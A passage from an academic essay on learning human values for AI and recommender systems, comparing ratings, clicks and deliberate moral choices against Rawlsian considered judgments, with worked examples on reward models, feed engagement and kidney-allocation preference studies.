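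*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, an earlier paper by the same author (Knight 2006), gives a numerical example. Principles P and Q each give a verdict on the same ten cases. A person accepts all ten of P's verdicts with little confidence. She accepts one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. The filter keeps only the judgment she holds with complete confidence, so Q wins. If complete confidence counts as 1 and little confidence as some smaller number w, P scores 10w and Q scores 1, so P wins whenever w is greater than 0.1. The filter in effect sets w at zero. Knight allows that one firm judgment might outweigh ten weak ones, but he thinks the person should decide this by reflecting rather than have it settled by the filter.

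Hesitant judgments can also be the better ones. Rechnitzer and Schmidt borrow an example from Sem de Maagt about times when most people regarded homosexuality as a sin. Someone who disagreed might well have been unsure, and a filter for confidence would have removed that judgment. The same filter might have failed with Huckleberry Finn, who was surer that helping Jim was stealing than of any reason to protect him. T. M. Scanlon defends a milder version of the condition, under which we would ideally account for every judgment but may start with the confident ones for practical reasons.

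The ban on personal stakes raises a more troubling problem. Kelly and McGrath point out that a person of colour has a strong interest in the judgment that nobody should receive less consideration because of their colour, so the filter seems to stop her from using it. Edward suggests that she could start from judgments in which she has less of an interest, such as that a university was wrong to fire a man for a tattoo that made no difference to his job. Principles that explain this verdict would also protect her. This approach may get her to the right principle, but she would have to leave out what she knows best. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think that Rawls would exclude her judgment only if she held it purely out of self-interest, but they ask why she should have to pass that test before her thought "I am being treated unfairly here" can count at all.

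One argument for the ban is that moral judgments are impartial by nature, so a self-interested judgment isn't a moral one. Whatever its merits in a theory of justice, this argument doesn't apply to a system meant to construct all of a person's values. Ana's hopes for her own career are partial, and a construction of her values that left them out would be incomplete. Berker notes in the handout that even within moral theory, excluding self-interested judgments biases the inquiry against ethical egoism, the view that people ought to pursue their own interests.

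Calm is not always an advantage. Berker suggests that outrage may be a better guide to terrible wrongs than a cool mood is. Rechnitzer and Schmidt add that people sometimes feel that something is unjust before they have the words to describe it. But the squash player who wants to smash his opponent's face isn't calm either. These cases don't support discarding every heated judgment or trusting them all.

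David Lewis would admit every opinion, whether firm or tentative, sophisticated or commonsensical. Rechnitzer and Schmidt come close to this, since they would remove the filter but still consider the reasons behind it, such as self-interest, anger or doubt, when two judgments conflict. Berker proposed much the same in 2007, arguing that a fixed filter shields its own rules from revision in a method that is supposed to leave everything open to revision. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also worry that people who keep only their confident judgments will be more reluctant to change them.

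In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) give the example of Oona, who filters her own beliefs. She believes that the American economic system is unjust, but on reflection she suspects that she may believe this only because she envies the very rich or doesn't understand how the system works, so she sets the belief aside. They distinguish filtering by the influences a person herself considers distorting from filtering by the influences that actually distort her judgment. A constructivist has reason to prefer Oona's own standard, since an outside standard would need a justification independent of her attitudes. But Oona could be wrong about how envy affects her, and psychologists might know better. She would probably want to hear from them, and if so, her own standard already gives their findings some authority.

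The best defence of the filter is that it saves time. A person with fewer judgments to examine will finish sooner, and is less likely to run out of time while a bias is still misleading her. Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether this would justify a filter in an urgent inquiry, and say that moral philosophy is rarely urgent. A company with a release date has a deadline, so this possible justification may be relevant to more of machine learning than of philosophy.

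They also keep one minimal requirement, which is that somebody must be at least slightly committed to the judgment, enough to accept it as a working hypothesis. This excludes made-up judgments that nobody holds. It would also exclude many non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the question.

### Whether a fitted model revises anything

Rechnitzer and Schmidt can let bad judgments in because they assume that someone will revise them later. Training a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons resembles Rawls's 1951 method. A considered judgment, as he then described it, consists of a list of the facts and competing interests and a verdict on which interest should come first, without reasons. Rawls looked for principles that would reproduce these verdicts case by case. A rater's comparison is also a preference given without reasons, and engineers want a model that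 reproduces it.

Even in 1951, though, Rawls required principles that an ordinary person could understand and apply. By 1971 he had also given up the idea that the best account of someone's sense of justice is the one that fits her existing judgments, because she may change them when she sees the principles behind them. He contrasted this with astronomy, where we can't change the planets' motions to suit a more attractive theory. A reward model is fitted to ratings as fixed data, just as an astronomical theory is fitted to those motions.

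Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two answers, and 90 choose *a* while 10 choose *b*. Under the formula for comparisons given earlier, the scores that best fit these ratings differ by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. With these scores, the model predicts a 90% chance that a rater will choose *a*. Fitting the scores doesn't require any rater to reconsider a choice, and the gap would be the same whether the 90 had skimmed the answers and the 10 had thought hard about them, or the reverse.

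A model tends to score similar answers alike, so one odd rating among thousands of contrary ones has very little effect. Rechnitzer and Schmidt likewise expect the search for systematic principles to put pressure on idiosyncratic judgments. But a person gives up such a judgment because she can find no convincing reasons for it, whereas the model discounts it because it is rare. The model would therefore also have discounted the first doubts that homosexuality was a sin.

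Knight describes Michael DePaul's distinction between conservative and radical versions of reflective equilibrium. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgments only to remove incoherence, and the strength of her initial commitments determines which ones go. Once someone has listed those commitments, DePaul says, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, reflection or an experience, such as watching a film about lives unlike one's own, can overturn even a strong commitment. DePaul and Knight both prefer the radical version because the conservative one assumes that people begin knowing as much about morality as they ever will. A reward model falls short of even the conservative version if its data don't record how strongly each person holds each judgment.

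To get closer to considered judgments, a system would have to go back to the people it learned from. It might tell Ana that she gave a thumbs-up to a reply that flattered her, show her a plainer reply, and ask whether she stands by the rating. It would need to present the considerations on each side, let her keep, withdraw or change the rating, and then use the new judgment in place of the old one. Recording her reason would also help, since she might withdraw the rating only to please whoever is asking.

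Doing this for every rating would be expensive. A language model could instead supply the arguments and predict what Ana would say after hearing them. Somebody would have to check those predictions occasionally against what she does say, because the revised judgments might otherwise be the model's own. Even when Ana responds herself, whoever selects the arguments can steer her. Rechnitzer and Schmidt avoid this by requiring the person to consider all the relevant arguments, but no company could show anyone all of them.

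### Turning the conditions into data

A designer needs a record of how well each judgment meets Rawls's conditions, whether she uses the conditions to discard judgments or only to weight them. Each condition suggests a measure, but each measure accepts some judgments that fail the condition and rejects some that meet it.

| Condition | What a dataset could record | Who passes but shouldn't | Who fails but shouldn't |
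|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to judge correctly | Whether the person reads optional background and corrects slips | A diligent worker guessing what the company wants | Someone who cares about the question but finds the forms tedious |
| Calm | Time taken, hour of the day, mood as she reports it | Someone who left the page open while cooking | Someone quick because she settled the question years ago |
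| No personal stake | How the company pays her and whether the result affects her | Someone defending her pride or her group | A victim of discrimination judging discrimination |
| Confidence | A rating from 0 to 100 | A confident bigot | A hesitant but thoughtful judge |
| Constancy | Her answer to the same question a month later | Someone who remembers her last answer and repeats it | Someone who changed her mind for a good reason |
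| Relevant information | What the screen showed her, and a short comprehension test | Someone who has absorbed a one-sided briefing | Someone who knows the subject at first hand but fails a test on the briefing |

The bigot passes because the measures cover only the circumstances of a judgment, not its content. Rawls had good reason to set up his conditions that way, since a filter for content would build the filter-maker's morality into the result. More measures of the same kind won't exclude the bigot. A conflict with something else he believes might change his view, but a filter doesn't test for conflicts.

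Filtering out hesitant judges matters more if they tend to hold the same opinion. Suppose a dataset has 900 conventional judgments and 100 dissenting ones, and that 80 per cent of the conventional judgments are confident but only 30 per cent of the dissenting ones are. A filter for confidence keeps 720 conventional judgments and 30 dissenting ones, so the dissenters' share falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Anyone who saw only the filtered data would underestimate the disagreement.

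The time people take to answer is also hard to interpret because, in some moral choices, longer thought goes with less stable answers. Selecting slow answers as the careful ones can therefore conflict with selecting stable ones, and a designer who filters for both needs to know which of the two she cares about.

Paying raters can give them the kind of stake that the filter is supposed to exclude. If they earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority, they have a reason to predict the majority's answer instead of giving their own. The resulting ratings will look stable and widely shared, but by the standards of 1951 none of them would count as considered judgments, because the raters stand to gain from their verdicts.

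Repeating a question is more useful when the record also shows what happened in between. Ana's later answer is probably the better guide to her values if a good argument changed her mind, but not if she answered differently only because the options came in a different order.

It may be easier to arrange good conditions for judgment than to detect them afterwards. Rawls observed that the positions of judges, umpires and referees encourage impartiality, so their verdicts can approximate considered judgments. A company could pay raters a flat fee, give them time, show them both sides of a dispute and let them return to a case the next day. These measures would remove some of the common excuses for a bad judgment, though they would not make raters thoughtful.

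Using all six measures as strict tests could exclude most judgments. If each measure independently let through 80 per cent of judgments, only about 26 per cent would pass all six. A designer who accepts Rechnitzer and Schmidt's argument would keep the other 74 per cent, store the measures beside each judgment, and let them affect its weight when judgments conflict. She would then have to choose the weights, and Knight's objection to the confidence condition applies here too, because by fixing a weight in advance she would settle something that the person was supposed to settle by reflecting.

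The minimal requirement of commitment needs to be measured separately. The simplest measure is a "no opinion" button and a follow-up question about whether the person would be willing to rely on her answer. Some people will still invent an opinion because they are embarrassed to have none, and others will press the button to finish faster. Without the button, though, a rater with no view must either skip the question or make up an answer, and a made-up answer would look the same in the data as a judgment.

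## Clicks, viewing time and other traces of behaviour

Ana's phone recorded ten late-night sessions, in which she opened outrage clips eight times and careful reporting twice. To infer her values from this record, a value learner needs a theory of how values lead to taps on a screen. A common theory is that people usually pick what they value more but sometimes make mistakes.

The exponential choice model makes this precise. In this model, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to e^u, where u is the option's utility, a number for how much she values it. With two options, she picks *a* over *b* in the ratio e^(u(a) − u(b)) to 1. The formula given earlier for comparing two AI answers is this two-option case. Ana picked clips over articles by four to one, so in the utilities that best fit her record, clips are ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than articles.

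But perhaps Ana, when she is tired, tends to do the opposite of what she values. To model this, we replace e^u with e^(−u), which makes her most likely to pick what she values least. The best fit is again a difference of 1.39, but now in favour of articles. Under both models, the chance of a clip is 80 per cent in any session, and the chance of exactly eight clips in ten sessions is about 30 per cent. More data wouldn't help anyone choose between the models, because they make the same prediction for every night.

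The record also leaves out what the app showed her. If the app listed four clips for every article and she tapped at random, she would open about eight clips and two articles in ten taps, even if she valued them equally. The company could fix this by logging what was on the screen, but it still couldn't tell from that log whether Ana was acting on her values or against them.

### Why a preference for simple theories doesn't help

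Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, which scores the things she might do, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. This holds even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

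A system that acts on a guess about a person's reward function can go badly wrong. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best one available. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. So we can't use a preference for short programs to tell whether Ana values clips and seeks them out, or values articles and avoids them.

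Some of the simplest theories of how a person's values relate to her behaviour are absurd. One is that she values whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. Another is that she has no values, only a fixed habit of behaving as she does. These theories contain hardly anything beyond a description of her behaviour. A believable theory has to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the number has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

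This part of the argument is less secure than the part about reversed signs, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture and program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true theory of human values is very short, though it is hard to see how without already knowing the theory. The argument about reversed signs only requires a language that can express a minus sign briefly.

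To infer people's values from their behaviour, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about what people are likely to value or what counts as acting sensibly. The observer can't get this claim from the observations themselves. People rely on such assumptions whenever they say that a friend drank more than he wanted to. They often agree in these judgments, so they must share some of the assumptions. But ideas of what is rational vary between cultures, and the values people report can change with the order of the questions.

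Ana says in her letter that she admires patient journalism. But writing a letter is also behaviour, and we could explain both the letter and the clicks by supposing that she values outrage and misleads her friends about it. To rule that out, we need the extra assumption that she is sincere, which is probably a good one. The designer's account of valuing adds further assumptions, because it determines whether a craving that Ana disowns belongs to her reward function or to her planner.

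### Sen on choice and preference

Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but note that a person who fails to reach a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

The economist Amartya Sen raises a different problem in *Rational Fools* (1977). If economists define a person's preference as whatever she chooses, anyone who chooses consistently satisfies her preferences, whether she is an egoist or a saint, and we learn nothing about what she cares about. If a preference is instead a state of mind, a choice is only fallible evidence of it.

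Sen's main example is commitment, in which someone knowingly chooses an option that will leave her worse off than another would, for instance because she thinks it is right. Ana might keep paying for a newspaper she seldom reads because she thinks her town needs reporters. A system that took her payments as a sign of enjoyment would be wrong. Her commitment involves a judgment about reasons, which is what Street's construction starts from, but a bank record doesn't show her reason.

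In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen describes a polite dinner guest who takes an apple when two are left in the basket but takes nothing when only one is left. The exponential model can't represent this if each option has a fixed utility. If she leaves the last apple nine times in ten, then in the model taking nothing has a utility ln 9 (about 2.2) higher than taking an apple. Adding a second, equally good apple makes the odds 9 to 1 to 1, so the model predicts she will still take nothing 82 per cent of the time. In fact she takes an apple, because one will be left for somebody else.

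An engineer could repair the model by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple" as different options. But she would first have to know that the guest cares about manners, and the purpose of the model was to find out the guest's attitudes.

### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Even a company that wanted only to benefit its users could harm them by giving them more of whatever they consume. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a host who refills a nearly empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping he would move it away. In their model, a person has an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that looks ahead, and the preferences of system 2 count as the person's actual preferences.

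On a feed, system 1 is drawn in by each item with probability p, and the person then goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would have been worth 1 to her elsewhere. The averages per session are:

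- Items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she consumes after she has had enough. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2 for Ana. The table shows what happens if the company makes the feed harder to leave (raising p) or makes it hold her interest longer (raising q).

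| Ana's feed | p | q | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to leave | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

The last two feeds have the same average session length, but one is worth nine times as much to her as the other. A company that measures only session length can't tell which one it has built. If it keeps raising p, her sessions lengthen to ten items, where her net benefit is zero, and any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the feed that maximises use always leaves the user with no net benefit.

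The conflict is weaker if the items that are hard to resist are also more enjoyable. If v rises with p, as 2 + 0.8p, Ana's net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, while her sessions keep getting longer, reaching between 13 and 14 items. Longer sessions are therefore a good sign only until p reaches 0.5.

A field experiment with YouTube users shows that more time can go with more satisfaction. *SwitchTube* (2026) compares a Focus mode, which puts search first, with an Explore mode, which puts recommendations first. Participants rated Focus higher for satisfaction, sense of control and fit with their goals, and they spent more time in it (a median of 145 minutes, against 117 in Explore). They were happier still when they could switch between the two, so they evidently found some use for recommendations. It would have been wrong to treat long viewing as a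 symptom of compulsion in these participants.

Kleinberg and colleagues make a normative assumption that system 2 has authority, rather than deriving this from the data. The assumption is plausible for a guest who wants the bowl moved. It is less plausible for Kubala's Rafael, who calls football a waste of time but is dejected when his team loses. If he does value football, his forward-looking self has left out one of the things he values.

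Systems that learn from behaviour may favour system 1 even if nobody intends it. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), Lerman argues that quick reactions are easier to predict than reflective ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A model judged by its predictions will therefore concentrate on them. The argument is theoretical, so the size of the effect on a real platform remains an open question.

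### What Twitter amplified and what its users wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

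Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, so measuring the algorithm's effect requires a comparison with the chronological set. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

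Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

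Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed for each user that put the ten tweets she most wanted first. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The share of political tweets that attacked the user's political opponents stayed about the same. People may want such tweets on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, a constructivist can't dismiss the attitude merely because it is unpleasant.

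The ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and the algorithm had chosen half of them. A larger pool might have included more civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. The users were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They said whether they wanted to see similar tweets while working through about twenty of them, so a "yes" is hardly a considered judgment. The audit shows that two signals disagree, but it doesn't establish that the stated one is the person's value.

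### What news readers open and what they say interests them

Outside politics and outrage, the disagreement looks milder at first. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 698 readers, the records included both their stated interests and the articles they opened. The category a reader opened most was among their stated interests in 77.22 per cent of cases.

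Much of that agreement would have arisen by chance, because many readers share the same popular interests. When Park shuffled the stated interests among readers, the figure was still 61.54 per cent. The real profiles scored 15.68 points higher, about two-fifths of the way from that baseline to a perfect match. Another chance baseline, which drew categories according to their popularity, was lower, at 54.81 per cent.

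Park also compared how readers divided their interest among categories with how they divided their clicks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The mean was 0.452. If Ana gave reporting a weight of 80 per cent and clips 20 per cent, then clicked in the opposite proportions, her cosine would be 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. The app had many more than two categories, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a cosine near 0.45 is compatible with quite a serious mismatch.

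Some of the mismatch is probably noise. The third of readers whose clicks differed most from their stated interests had a median of only two clicks, which can't represent five interests. The third whose clicks differed least had a median of eight. Among readers with at least ten clicks, the overlap was larger but still far from complete.

The clicks also recorded little about attention, because the app logged that a reader had opened an article but not how long she stayed or whether she finished it. About 65 per cent of the clicks came from headline sections, where an article's position can attract readers who have no special interest in its subject. The stated interests in Park's data are limited too, because the app kept only each reader's latest profile. If a reader changed her mind in March and updated her profile in June, her earlier clicks would look like lapses from her stated interests.

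### Feeds that follow what people say they want

If people's clicks differ from their stated wishes, researchers can rank a feed by the wishes and see what people think of it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried this on YouTube Shorts with a browser extension. The extension occasionally asks people questions while they scroll, such as whether they want more videos like the one on the screen. It then removes or inserts videos, and simulates how people would behave if they acted on their stated wishes, so that YouTube's own algorithm will pick up those wishes.

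Fifteen people took part for ten days, some using Compass and others a version in which they had to take the initiative themselves. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of the Compass feeds and 20.3 per cent of the comparison group's. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, whereas the comparison group hardly ever did. The percentages are rough because so few people took part, but the difference in revisions suggests that a preference entered once on a settings page soon becomes outdated.

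Many people also find it hard to state what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them, raising questions they might not have thought of, such as how much sarcasm a humorous feed should allow. Afterwards, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, while 29 per cent preferred the one built from their own first description. People who revised their descriptions alone, using similar written instructions, showed no clear improvement.

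Some of the recorded preferences may have been the language model's own suggestions, which is a risk whenever a model guides reflection. Of the participants, 29 per cent liked their first attempt better, which is a reason to let people reject the result.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 young adults build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found their feeds more satisfying than one designed for engagement, and the sources were more reliable. But the study left out four people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, so it can't show how often the two conflict. Choosing for an imaginary person may also bring out ideas about what people in general ought to read, which would be the wrong input for constructing the chooser's own values.

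Companies have begun to use stated satisfaction on a much larger scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers in which viewers rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests. Meta credits the model with raising both engagement and satisfaction. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, only 48.3 per cent of the matches that Meta's earlier rules identified as true interests were correct. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on another short-video platform, in which watch time and stated satisfaction both rose.

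These results fit the part of the two-system model where use and benefit increase together. They may also reflect which methods companies choose to keep and publish, since a change that made users happier but cut their viewing time would be harder to defend to advertisers. Users can also think that something "matches my interests" without thinking that it "is worth my time".

A different policy, ranking posts by someone else's idea of good content, had mixed results in the largest of these experiments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, promoting posts that might reduce hostility between political parties or inform readers. Political hostility fell slightly. Time spent fell by about 0.4 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.3 on X. People also reported somewhat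 worse experiences. The changes may have been good for society, but they were based on the researchers' values, and replacing clicks with those would bring a system no closer to Ana's values.

### When behaviour is the better evidence

Economists trust choices over words because people's answers can fail to predict what they do, and respondents may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Behaviour can also reveal a concern that conflicts with someone's judgments, as when Huckleberry Finn protects Jim though he believes it is wrong. A value learner would lose this evidence if it discarded all behaviour, so it needs a way to tell informative acts from uninformative ones.

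How well behaviour reflects people's values depends greatly on the kind of act. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then measured how closely the users' ranking of values matched the ranking in the posts, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Agreement was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed and −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted.

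Likes and reposts also agreed with people's stated values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did much worse, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has nevertheless given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The figures for individual actions come from only 149 people who did something measurable within a day, and Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that replies cause the algorithm's poor score. Still, the results count against treating all engagement alike, since an angry reply may very clearly express the opposite of the value in the post.

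Following an account is more deliberate than replying, but a follow can be left over from years ago. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, a field experiment on Facebook, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) prompted people to choose actively which news outlets to follow. Their lists became less partisan and closer to their stated preferences, so the original lists must have been partly due to inertia. Even a recent follow may partly reflect what a platform has been showing, because feeds can influence attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found such an influence on political opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

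A choice tends to be stronger evidence of what someone values when they give up more to make it. If Ana renews her newspaper by hand every month for 15 dollars, she repeatedly gives up whatever else the money would buy, which suggests that the paper matters to her at least that much. If the subscription renewed automatically, a payment might show only that she had forgotten about it. Opening a clip takes her a second or two, so it shows very little about how much she values the clip. What people give up also has to be judged relative to what they have, since a reader who can't spare 15 dollars may care about journalism as much as Ana does.

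People sometimes make sacrifices for things they don't value, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does when he pays for his drug, so a value learner should also look for efforts to resist a habit. In *SwitchTube*'s survey, about half of the YouTube users were trying to change how they used YouTube or were about to try. If Ana set her phone to hide clips after ten at night, and turned the setting back on each time she gave in, that would be evidence against inferring her values from the eight clips.

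A designer still needs an assumption to give the phone setting more weight than the clips. Frankfurt's account would provide one, since Ana seems not to want her craving to determine what she does. Watson would also ask whether she thinks the clips are worthless or only fears being tired at work. A company may have trouble collecting such evidence, because some of the clearest acts, such as deleting the app, end the record. A system trained only on current users would miss the people who left.

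## Deliberate choices between moral cases

Researchers can avoid guessing what a click means by describing a moral case to someone and asking what ought to happen. They usually offer two options that differ in several ways, then infer from many such choices how much each difference matters. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) collected 39.61 million choices this way, through a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, in sessions of thirteen accidents that varied nine factors, such as how many would die, how old they were and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. To estimate how much age counted, the researchers compared how often visitors spared young and old characters while everything else varied, and found that the young were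 spared 49 percentage points more often.

Programs that arrange kidney exchanges raise similar moral questions about whom to favour. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) discusses these exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. A program chooses the trades because finding the best set is too large a calculation for people. To find out whom people would favour, researchers show them two imaginary patients and ask who should get the only kidney.

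An answer to that question looks much closer to a considered judgment than opening a clip does. It is about who *should* get the kidney, so it has the kind of content that a constructivist's procedure needs. A paid volunteer at her desk has the facts in front of her and no personal stake in who gets the kidney, so she could be the calm, informed and disinterested judge that Rawls wanted.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants took a median of six seconds to compare two patients on five facts. They may decide this quickly partly because they have no stake in the choice and nobody's life depends on it. Doctors or patients might respond differently. Participants also see only the facts that the researchers chose. For example, a participant who reads that a patient used to have four drinks a day can't ask whether he has stopped.

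### Fitting weights to Ana's choices

Suppose Ana judges twenty pairs of patients. In ten pairs, one patient would gain ten more years of life than the other, and she picks that patient nine times. In the other ten, one patient has waited four years longer, and she picks that patient eight times. The patients in each pair are otherwise alike.

Boerstler and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model, which applies the exponential choice model to options described by their features. Each patient's score is the sum of the facts about that patient, each multiplied by a weight. The difference between two scores gives the logarithm of the odds that Ana picks A over B:

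ln(P(A)/P(B)) = w₁ × (difference in years of life gained) + w₂ × (difference in years waited)

In the first ten pairs the odds were 9 to 1, so 10 × w₁ = ln 9, and w₁ is about 0.22. In the others they were 4 to 1, so 4 × w₂ = ln 4, and w₂ is about 0.35. A year of waiting therefore counts the same as about 1.6 years of life.

The model can now predict choices that Ana hasn't made. If A would gain ten more years but B has waited four years longer, the scores differ by 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which gives A a 69 per cent chance of being chosen. If B had waited about 6.3 years longer, the scores would be equal. Real studies use the same principle, but they mix many differences in each pair and fit all the weights at once.

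### Thresholds and reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty Americans while they judged three pairs of kidney patients. Half applied thresholds to the facts or otherwise transformed them before weighing them. One participant saw no difference between a patient with one child and one with two, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

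If Ana thinks about waiting time in this way, her weight of 0.35 is misleading. Suppose six of her ten waiting-time pairs straddled the five-year mark (three years against seven, say) and four didn't (zero years against four). If she always chose the longer-waiting patient in the six and picked at random in the four, she would choose the longer-waiting patient about eight times in ten, the rate her weight was fitted to. The model would predict an 80 per cent chance in every pair, but the true chance would be 100 per cent in six of them and 50 per cent in the rest. A more flexible model could learn the threshold if it had enough of her choices.

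A more flexible model wouldn't reveal her reasons. Some interviewees counted waiting time because they thought long waiters needed a kidney more urgently, some because they thought long waiters had suffered most, and some because it was simply their turn. All of them could have the same fitted weight. But if better dialysis removed the danger and the suffering, only the people who cared about turns would still have their reason to count the years. Interviewees also had different reasons for counting past drinking. Some took it as a sign of how a patient would look after the new kidney, and others blamed the patient for it, so they might disagree about someone who had been sober for ten years. Street's procedure tests judgments about reasons against one another, and we can't tell from a weight which reason to test.

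### People who would rather not choose

Most studies of this kind also require people to favour one side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simplified Moral Machine in which some participants had a third option, to treat both groups equally. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who had the third option took it.

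In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's designers objected that the third option was more attractive because only the first two mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had also tested a version in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6 per cent of participants still wanted it to ignore gender.

After judging the accidents, 585,531 visitors also adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. They still tended to favour the young. On social status, they mostly chose equal treatment, although visitors' choices between accidents had favoured people of higher status. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, so some of the agreement on age may come from visitors who moved it only a little. The starting positions explain the status result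 less easily, because it differed from the earlier choices. A system fitted only to those choices would have attributed to these people a preference for higher status that they rejected when they could choose equal treatment.

We also cannot treat every refusal to choose as a tie. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same fifteen kidney-allocation cases and let only one group opt for a coin flip. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each case received 83 per cent of the votes overall. The other group chose the coin flip in 30 per cent of its answers. Splitting those flips evenly between the patients gives the popular ones 77 per cent, and ignoring the flips gives them 89 per cent, so neither method reproduces the 83 per cent from the group that had to choose.

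People deciding which of two patients should get a kidney may want to flip a coin because the patients are too similar, because both deserve it, or because each has a better claim in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues built a model for each explanation, and none fitted everybody. They also describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. Forced choices would therefore give weight to a one-drink difference that most participants would rather not use to decide.

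Training a language model on data that include refusals to choose doesn't guarantee that it will refuse in the same cases as people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) let several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, but the models rarely did. Four smaller models did flip coins after training on 3,960 human decisions. But more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the flips that people made.

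### The same patients on another day

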